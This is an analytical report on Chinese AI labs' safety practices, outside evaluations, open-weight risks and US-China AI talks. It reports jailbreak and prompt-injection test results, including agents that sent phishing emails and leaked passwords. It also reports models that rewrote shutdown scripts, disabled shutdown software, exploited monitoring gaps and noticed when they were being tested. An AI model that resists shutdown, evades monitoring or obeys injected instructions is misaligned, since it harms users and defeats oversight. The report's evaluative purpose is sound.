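In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had retrained on 1,000 Huawei chips, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei said the model blocked nearly 100% of ordinary attempts to get toxic speech, politically sensitive content or encouragement to break the law, and lost less than 1% of R1's performance. When users disguised their requests, for instance as role play, the share it blocked fell to 40%.

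Huawei's figures mainly measure the kind of safety that Chinese law requires. They don't cover whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen or try to prevent its own shutdown. They suggest that a Chinese company can easily add refusals when it has a reason to. The fall from nearly 100% to 40% reflects the same weakness that foreign testers keep finding in other Chinese models.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation shows that a model's compliance with Chinese content rules can differ greatly from its resistance to misuse. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Some of that may come from Chinese training data, but it is what one would expect from a company that follows Chinese content rules. Yet the most secure DeepSeek model tested, an update of R1, answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when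 the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Chinese institutions do study the second kind of safety. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A developer that followed its advice would work on hacking before shutdown resistance.

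### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

The paper that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025 is almost entirely about reasoning. It mentions a final round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, and says the model lost some points on a Chinese factual quiz after safety training because it refused certain questions. It has no results on weapons, hacking or loss of control.

In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek added results from public and in-house safety tests, including tests in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior with the company's own filters running. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives. But these tests mostly measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and they don't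 show how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

CAISI published its 94% figure two weeks later. Both results may be right, since DeepSeek compared R1 with a model more than a year old, while CAISI's American models included GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Those models also included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

CAISI found a similar weakness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An attacker can hide an instruction in something the agent has to read, such as an email. Agents based on the R1 update were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. These attacks harm the user, so a company that deploys the model has its own reasons to want better safeguards.

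DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In May, the AI-safety research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers had bypassed the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including hacking, terrorism and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One published jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, which suggests that nobody had fixed a publicly known weakness. FAR.AI and CAISI ran different tests, so FAR.AI's higher figure doesn't show that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse, but there was no visible improvement either.

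DeepSeek's documents hadn't visibly improved either. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until about six weeks after V4's release, gave the company an F for risk assessment. That category covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have kept publishing safety discussions as long as the one in *Nature*.

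In the second half of the year, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test an updated model. The two agreed the fee in advance, Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) compares the model with its April version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

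The evaluation found that the August model was less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. The main concerns were hacking and biology. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure had failed. It was much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

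When attackers adapted their methods to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. DeepSeek's filters restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

DeepSeek paid for the work, and Concordia AI would presumably like other Chinese labs to hire it, which could have biased the results, though the unflattering findings make this less of a worry. A bigger problem is that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly for shutdown resistance. The 40% rate at which it rewrote shutdown scripts without filters might therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real use. Concordia AI also tested the model only through DeepSeek's online interface, so it didn't measure how the model behaves after someone has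 retrained the weights.

Other Chinese testers had similarly mixed results. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

DeepSeek's December policy should make its next models easier to judge. The company promises a model card, a short document about a model's abilities and risks, with every general-purpose release, but a technical report only where it considers one appropriate (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). ChinaTechNews adds that each card will state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish. Model evaluators must also work independently of the people who manage releases.

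As Liu explains, DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This is unusually thoughtful, because a test of ability alone would treat both the same way. But DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of how far a top-tier model is from its red lines, so readers of the model card will learn what DeepSeek concluded but may not see enough evidence to check it. The company's ethics committee consists of its own managers and staff, though it can invite outside experts.

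### Moonshot

Moonshot isn't in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the best evidence about it comes from outside tests of its models. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. They published this on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July.

This doesn't show that K3 was more prone to attack than the American models, which the institutes tested without their system-level safeguards. But ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off, and K3 had no such safeguards, at least for the tasks in the test.

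In September, researchers broke through Kimi's safeguards and got advice on bioweapons, bdnews24 reported in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). The headline would be the same whether the advice was good or bad, so the result is stronger evidence that Kimi's safeguards are weak than that it can help someone build a weapon.

The following month, Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practises tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, gives the company's own results. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without the changes scored 90.5%, so the failure rate doubled.

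K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of this ability but didn't reverse it. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability, which is similar to DeepSeek's idea of comparing each model with what people can already get. If the figures are right, this is the clearest case of a Chinese lab making an open model less capable for safety reasons. It would be much more convincing if outsiders tested the model with and without the changes, but only Moonshot has the version without them.

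K3's weakness at hacking, by contrast, may have had nothing to do with caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking questions, so K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from those answers. Moonshot's use of Claude's answers is an allegation, and K3's weakness could have other causes, such as a lack of good training tasks. But a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is evidence of good safety practice only if the developer intended it.

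### Alibaba and Zhipu

There is less outside evidence on Alibaba and Zhipu, and most of it comes from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They thought Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks and that the company was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. One reviewer thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents took actions without permission. Alibaba's Qwen team and its security team both have a role in safety.

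The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than the other Chinese companies, with some research on safety built into its products and some preparation for incidents. It was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's 2026 questionnaire. But both companies got an F for risk assessment, because they had published so little about tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute also criticised their reliance on government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

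Zhipu has since released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after a security review. A staged release gives testers time to find problems, but it helps only if the company is prepared to stop between stages.

The four companies compare roughly as follows:

| Practice | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, since December 2026 | None as of June 2026 | Not assessed by the Future of Life Institute | None as of June 2026 |
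| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Required by the new policy; little published earlier | Little published | Own hacking test for K3.1 Pro | Security review of GLM 5.3; little published earlier |
| Safety results in technical reports and announcements | Substantial in the *Nature* paper on R1, brief in the original | Some results on misbehaviour | Hacking scores for K3.1 Pro | More open than its Chinese peers, but few details |
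| Outside testing | Commissioned from Concordia AI; also CAISI and FAR.AI | Concordia AI's monitoring | UK AISI and CAISI; Concordia AI for comparison | Concordia AI for comparison |
| Behaviour under misuse tests | Safeguards failed 98–100% of the time in May 2026; better by November but still weak under attack | Fairly good on standard benchmarks; China Media Project's simple jailbreak worked on Qwen3-Max | Attempted offensive hacking; gave bioweapons advice after a jailbreak | Fairly good on standard benchmarks |

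DeepSeek looks worst in the last row partly because more people have attacked its models and published the results, so the row isn't a ranking. A company that nobody has tested will have no published failures, and Alibaba's and Zhipu's models might do just as badly in FAR.AI's tests.

### What the safety grades measure

The latest Future of Life Institute grades, from July 2026, put all three Chinese companies near the bottom, but not alone there. The table includes Anthropic, which came first, and xAI, another American company, for comparison:

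| Category | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | D | D− | D | D |
| Overall, summer 2026 | C+ | D− | D− | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D− | F |
| Current harms | B− | C− | C− | F | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | D− | D− | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D− | F | F |
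| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D− |

Seven outside experts assign the grades. They review evidence on 37 indicators in six categories and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them across reviewers and then across categories. DeepSeek scored 0.47 overall, Alibaba 0.87 and Anthropic 2.66. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last with 0.33.

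The grades are based mostly on what companies have made public, so they measure openness as well as conduct. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little on safety or just discloses little. This matters more for companies that didn't fill in the questionnaire, which included Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A Chinese lab might also send its test results to a regulator, or describe them in a Chinese document that foreign reviewers are unlikely to see.

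Some indicators favour Western companies more directly, such as reporting to a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice and endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute itself organised. All three belong to the information-sharing category, and none measures whether a model helps people make weapons.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to correct for this. It gives reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation in each category, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The correction may help Chinese companies a little. Reviewers for the previous edition praised practices that Chinese law requires, and the summer edition concludes that the companies' ratings largely reflect that law rather than their own leadership on safety.

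The current-harms category is probably the fairest comparison, since it relies heavily on how models perform in standard tests. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C−, above Meta and xAI, which suggests that poor documentation explains part of the Chinese developers' low overall grades. It can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek did badly on the benchmarks too. Standard tests are also easier to withstand than a determined attack, so a model could earn a C− with safeguards that would fail against one.

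The panel gained a member and the institute added two indicators to the current-harms category, so DeepSeek's fall from a D to an F doesn't show that its conduct got worse in the first half of 2026. The grade is also out of date, since the evidence stops six months before DeepSeek published its policy. DeepSeek should get a better mark for its framework in the next edition, though perhaps not for anything else.

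### Better safeguards and more risk

Grades from two editions are a poor guide to trends. Concordia AI's monitoring platform is a better one because it repeats the same kinds of test. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers and four areas of risk: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In the platform's first report, the misuse risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell.

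The trends in 2026 were more mixed. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. These results cover developers in several countries, so they don't show that Chinese labs did worse than others. Concordia AI had also just moved to a new version of the platform, which may have affected the comparison.

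It may sound contradictory for safeguards to improve while risk rises, but the two are quite compatible. In a simple model,

$$\text{risk} = \text{capability} \times \text{share of harmful requests answered}$$

Suppose a lab's old model has a capability of 20 and answers half of the harmful requests it gets, so its risk is 10 (20 × 0.5). The new model has a capability of 60 and answers only 40% of them. Its safeguards are better, but its risk is 24 (60 × 0.4). It would have to answer fewer than one in six harmful requests to be less risky than the old model. A lab approaching the frontier therefore has to improve its safeguards quickly just to keep the risk from growing.

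The May announcement also seems to conflict with FAR.AI's test that month, in which DeepSeek's safeguards almost completely failed. But Concordia AI's report covered the first quarter of the year, before V4 came out. A model can also learn to refuse plain requests for help with a weapon without getting better at recognising disguised ones. That kind of progress would stop careless or impulsive users but do little against anyone willing to look up a published jailbreak.

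China's official tests may eventually provide another check. According to ChinAI, companies register for CAICT's 2026 assessments and receive certificates afterwards. Participation is voluntary, so a lab that expects to do badly can skip them.

### After the download

Most of these tests measure a model as its developer supplies it, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train out the refusals. Retraining takes far less data and computing power than building the model did, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model. The developer also cannot close an attacker's account or fix a jailbreak for every user at once, as it could with a model it hosts.

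According to Concordia AI's figures, filters gave DeepSeek's August model 18 to 47 points of protection under attack. Someone who downloads the model and adds no filters loses that protection, and retraining could remove much of the remaining protection. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning that open models with growing hacking ability create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The number of copies also matters. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Those models were released before almost all the improvements that outsiders have since measured.

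American models would have much the same problem if their makers published the weights, because much of their protection comes from systems on the company's servers. Some of the difference between Chinese and American labs therefore comes from how they release models. A Chinese lab that copied every American safeguard would still lose most of the server-side ones once it published the weights.

Removing hazardous training data, as Moonshot did, lasts longer because an attacker has to restore the missing ability rather than just unlock it. Restoring hacking ability may not be very hard, since a strong programming model already has most of the necessary knowledge. Even with the data removed, K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of its score. The method might work better for biology, where the dangerous details are more specialised and harder to work out from general knowledge.

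Open weights also let other people add protection. Huawei could make DeepSeek-R1-Safe without asking DeepSeek, and any bank that runs Kimi can add its own filters. Open-weight models can also be used for defense. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used them to help fight off a hacking attempt by OpenAI models in July 2026. DeepSeek's policy cites the same kind of defensive use, which is a real benefit. But that benefit depends on people choosing to use the models well, and safeguards are meant for people who don't.

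## Whether outside engagement changed Chinese practice

Foreign ideas have clearly shaped the documents and institutions of Chinese AI safety. There is much less evidence that these ideas have changed which models Chinese companies release, or how they release them. The best candidate for such a change is DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which takes some of its categories from a Chinese framework that drew on foreign work. But DeepSeek published the policy a month after Chinese officials promised faster AI legislation, so foreign contact is only one possible reason for it.

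### Telling influence from coincidence

A lab that becomes safer after meeting foreigners might have done so anyway. A good case for foreign influence has four parts:

1. The change came after the contact.
2. It resembles what the foreigners proposed, ideally in details that the Chinese side was unlikely to think of independently.
3. There is a known channel, such as a person who attended the talks or software that both sides used.
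4. Domestic causes, such as a new Chinese law, don't explain the change better.

Some resemblances are much better evidence than others. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a Chinese pledge copied a foreign one or that it didn't. After noticing a shared detail, they should update the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{detail if copied})}{P(\text{detail if not copied})}$$

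Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pledge is equally likely to be copied or independent, and that identical phrases would appear in 80% of copied pledges and 5% of independent ones. Finding identical phrases would then raise the probability of copying from 50% to about 94%. A promise to test models before release might appear in 90% of copied pledges but also in 60% of independent ones, because Chinese law already requires some testing. Finding that promise alone would raise the probability only from 50% to 60%.

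The fourth condition can be too strict. Suppose foreign scientists persuade a Chinese adviser, and the adviser persuades an official to write a rule. The rule is a domestic cause of what the labs do, but the scientists deserve some of the credit.

A case that meets all four conditions may still show only that foreigners influenced a document. Engagement prevents harm when it leads a commercial developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, add a protection, or withhold dangerous weights.

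### A borrowed pledge

The AIIA Commitments do well on the first three conditions. They appeared seven months after the Seoul summit and share some wording with the text signed there. At least one of their 17 signatories, Zhipu, knew the Seoul text well because it had signed it.

There was also a domestic push for AI safety. In July 2024, between the two pledges, the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. That call might have led to some kind of industry pledge without Seoul, but it doesn't explain the phrases the two pledges share. Probably, Chinese politics created the demand for a pledge and the Chinese pledge was drafted from the Seoul one.

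*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that foreign safety ideas spread best when Chinese institutions adopt them for China's own reasons. The drawback is that these institutions also choose what to leave out, and the AIIA pledge omits the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Nobody has traced a commercial release decision to the pledge.

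### Shanghai's framework and British software

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a process for monitoring and managing severe risks from advanced models. They also published results from testing Chinese and foreign models against it.

Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory used Inspect, a UK AISI program for testing AI models, and that Chinese institutions had previously done little work on deception by AI systems or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. There was also a personal channel through Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who had helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and published that January.

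This is strong evidence that foreign work influenced Chinese testing, but weaker evidence that engagement itself did. Anyone can download Inspect, so the laboratory could have used it without speaking to anyone in Britain. If the software mattered more than the meetings, a foreign institute might do more good by publishing its tools than by sending delegations.

The main domestic explanation for the Shanghai framework is a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, only the second China's top leaders had held on the subject. The official summary called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and the framework fits that description well. But three months is a short time to write a framework and test 18 models, so the work had probably begun earlier. The session also doesn't explain why the laboratory studied the same risks as American and British testers,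 with similar methods.

Chinese scientists had already built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests covering hacking, psychological manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so foreign contact probably didn't start this research. Foreign tools and examples more likely helped evaluators go further and produce results that foreigners could compare with their own.

The framework didn't bind any commercial developer when it came out. Seventeen months later, DeepSeek used some of the framework's red-line categories in a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. So foreign ideas plausibly reached a leading lab's release rules through two Chinese organisations.

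Foreigners may not have caused DeepSeek to adopt such rules. The company may have decided to write a policy for its own reasons, then used the Shanghai list because it was available. The rules also don't show that DeepSeek's decisions have changed, and the company has had almost no time to hold back a model under them.

### An institute for meeting foreigners

Of the three cases, CnAISDA has the clearest foreign origin and the least connection to releases. In November 2023, Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, and some Chinese experts soon wanted a Chinese counterpart.

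At a conference in Beijing the following June, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed to represent one. Instead of choosing between them, China eventually formed a network of existing institutions, which it launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as its version of an AI safety institute.

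The Third Plenum doesn't explain this very well. Many observers expected its call for a supervision system to produce a domestic body that tests frontier models, but CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's name also varies with the audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

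Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, foreign contact led to the organisation's creation without making anyone in power much more worried about catastrophic risk. They think CnAISDA could still matter by giving more influence to experts who are worried.

There is no sign that CnAISDA has changed a commercial release. A document presented at its launch proposed that the world should have the means to stop people distributing and running dangerous models, which would matter a great deal for open weights. But Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA and is its best-known supporter, argued in an op-ed that month for the safety of open-source models. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but thought their openness made problems easier to find. She was therefore defending what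 the labs were already doing on the question that matters most for Chinese releases.

### What expert dialogues did

Several of CnAISDA's leaders had already been meeting foreign scientists. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese and Western experts have issued statements on existential risks from AI at these meetings. Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, signed two of the three statements that Singer and colleagues counted.

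Some Chinese scientists have worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s, so these people may have held their views before the dialogues. In 2021, two years before IDAIS began, a government advisory committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms under which AI should always remain under human control. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to join a dialogue about its dangers, so their views afterwards are weak evidence of its effect.

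The dialogues may have raised the experts' standing more than they changed their beliefs. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese participation at Bletchley and in a 2023 statement on extinction risk made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it ranked below economic growth. Yao has also repeated the warning in China, telling a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that without action, humans were "going to be eliminated".

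American policy has made some of this contact harder. In March 2025, the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but its exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so cautious American researchers might stay away. Singapore has worked with the same academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses, which suggests that third countries can sometimes do work that is awkward for the United States.

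### What China might have done anyway

Among domestic causes, China's registration rules most clearly affect releases, because they can delay a public chatbot or force changes to it, which no foreign pledge can do. But the rules mostly concern politically sensitive content, so they explain why Chinese models refuse certain political questions much better than why anyone would test whether the models could help someone make bioweapons. Because the rules apply to public services, they also give officials less control over model weights that a company posts online.

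The 2023 regulation behind these rules shows that Chinese regulators, as well as foreign safety advocates, can change what Chinese companies do. It followed rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, which came well before most of the contact described here. Economic worries then influenced the final text of July 2023, which was less strict than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety.

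The national AI Safety Governance Framework is a stronger alternative to foreign influence as an explanation for Chinese developers' attention to catastrophic risk. A Chinese standards committee published the first version in September 2024, three months before the AIIA Commitments, and listed loss of control among AI's possible future dangers. A company or laboratory could have picked up the subject from the framework without attending any foreign meetings. However, the framework is guidance and doesn't oblige a company to withhold a model.

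Two events in November 2026 are relevant mainly to DeepSeek. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. DeepSeek published its policy, which also covers loss of control, on 3 December.

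A company that expects a new law has good reasons to write its own rules first, because it can show officials a version it could accept and may avoid a rushed change later. This is the best domestic explanation for the policy, and it's at least as plausible as foreign influence. But DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to test its model before November, and such a detailed policy probably took more than a few weeks to write, so the November events may explain its timing better than its content. They can't explain the AIIA Commitments, the Shanghai framework or CnAISDA, which all came at least 15 months earlier.

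The *Qiushi* essay also shows how hard it is to separate domestic causes from foreign ones. It warned of an "intelligence explosion", an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Chinese writers could have learned of it from books, foreign colleagues or their own scientists, so its foreign origin isn't evidence that any particular meeting worked.

### Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot

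Comparing Zhipu with DeepSeek does not clearly show that direct contact with foreigners makes companies safer. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments and answered the Future of Life Institute's latest questionnaire, while DeepSeek did neither. Of the two, however, only DeepSeek has public rules for releasing weights. Zhipu's overall grade was slightly better, but partly because it disclosed more.

The comparison doesn't show that contact is useless, because the two companies differ in many other ways. Singer and colleagues report that DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping within weeks of R1's release. DeepSeek may therefore have felt more domestic pressure to look responsible. Its founder can also impose a policy without persuading many shareholders.

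DeepSeek has also had some foreign influence. It hired Concordia AI, whose staff talk regularly with Western researchers. *Nature*'s reviewers may have asked for the safety tests that DeepSeek added to its R1 paper. If they did, that is a clear case of outsiders changing what a Chinese lab disclosed, though R1's weights had already been public for eight months when the paper came out.

Moonshot signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor the AIIA Commitments, yet it made the clearest change to a released model of any of the three companies when it deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced this three months after UK AISI and CAISI published their test of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

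The timing and subject are consistent with foreign influence, but that influence would have come through public scrutiny rather than dialogue. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to reassure cloud companies and future shareholders, and it could have decided to limit the model's hacking ability independently of the test. Still, a published test that customers can read may put more pressure on a company than an unchecked pledge.

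Better evidence would be hard to get even from an ideal experiment. Suppose a foreign institute offered a workshop on biological testing to six Chinese labs, chosen at random from 12. A year later, four of the six have started such tests, compared with one of the other six. That looks impressive, but if the workshop did nothing and five labs were going to start anyway, the chance that at least four of them would be in the invited group is

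$$\frac{\binom{6}{4}\binom{6}{1} + \binom{6}{5}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{12}{5}} = \frac{96}{792} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. There are too few frontier labs for statistics to settle the matter. Detailed accounts from inside the companies would be more useful, particularly if they showed who proposed a test and what happened to the release when the results came in.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks achieved little because the delegations had come to discuss different things. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next American administration was less interested in safety talks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

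Contact between the US and Chinese leaders resumed through trade. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments then set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the Beijing summit and the Washington summit that followed in September. The specific AI arrangements date from September.

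On 7 September, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to reports of a coming AI dialogue by saying that the two countries were in contact on the subject, according to Xinhua. Global Times reported that officials held the first session later that month, during the eighth round of trade consultations.

During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

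The two governments described the deal slightly differently in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". The White House had also said both sides agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese statement didn't use it.

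The incident channel has a bigger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it's unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to shut down an American hospital. No Chinese lab or official took part, and the lab that made the model can't switch it off. The two governments would need to decide in advance whether China should warn the United States if it learned of the plan, and whether the lab would have to help.

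Neither government fully supported the dialogue. Within days of the summit, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking but still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

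### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Expectations rose again before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to the exchange of testing methods that Knight and Singer recommend. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the meeting to advance the new dialogue.

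The public accounts of the meeting are less specific about testing:

| Source | Result or position on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, speaking to NBC | Both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but didn't define "minimum" |
| Bessent, speaking to CNBC | Both leaders agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI |
| Xinhua, reporting Xi's remarks | The two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

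BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports Trump's remarks and notes that he said the same day he wouldn't allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. The "minimum guardrails" could therefore be very limited.

Bessent's account is the most concrete. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that US-Chinese competition wouldn't affect the agreement. The agreement appears to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major military operations. It could prevent a disaster, but it doesn't directly affect what DeepSeek or Moonshot releases.

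Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. The only joint plan it mentions concerns the whole U.S.-China relationship, not AI in particular. The military agreement is probably real, because Xi's remarks are consistent with it, but the details come only from Bessent.

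It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November round. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials might count that as the round, but neither Bessent's CNBC interview nor Xinhua's report describes a separate session or any comparison of testing practices. DeepSeek published its policy two weeks after the summit, but there is no known channel linking the summit to the policy, and the company had probably started working on it before the summit.

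### Why the governments talked

Closeness, cyber incidents and trade diplomacy could each have brought about the 2026 talks, but they explain different things.

Closeness to the frontier is the weakest explanation for the timing of talks, because a small gap is neither necessary for talks nor enough to produce them. In Epoch AI's series, the Chinese lag was longest in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks. When R1 made the gap look much smaller in January 2025, the US government became less interested in safety talks, and the next official AI dialogue came 20 months later.

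Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier may still have helped bring about the 2026 deal. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 two months before the September summit, and Berkowitz reads the deal as an acknowledgement that China is serious competition. But Bessent drew a different lesson from Chinese progress, saying after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

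Cyber incidents better explain the subject of the talks. Officials worried about sudden attacks or out-of-control systems would likely want an incident channel, and by September they had plenty of examples. OpenAI's models had tried to hack Hugging Face in July. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that shortly before the summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities.

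ABC News also thinks warnings from American AI executives, including Amodei, helped create the conditions for the summit. The warnings may have made AI more prominent there, but they can't have started the process, because Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, five days after China's foreign ministry answered a question about the planned dialogue.

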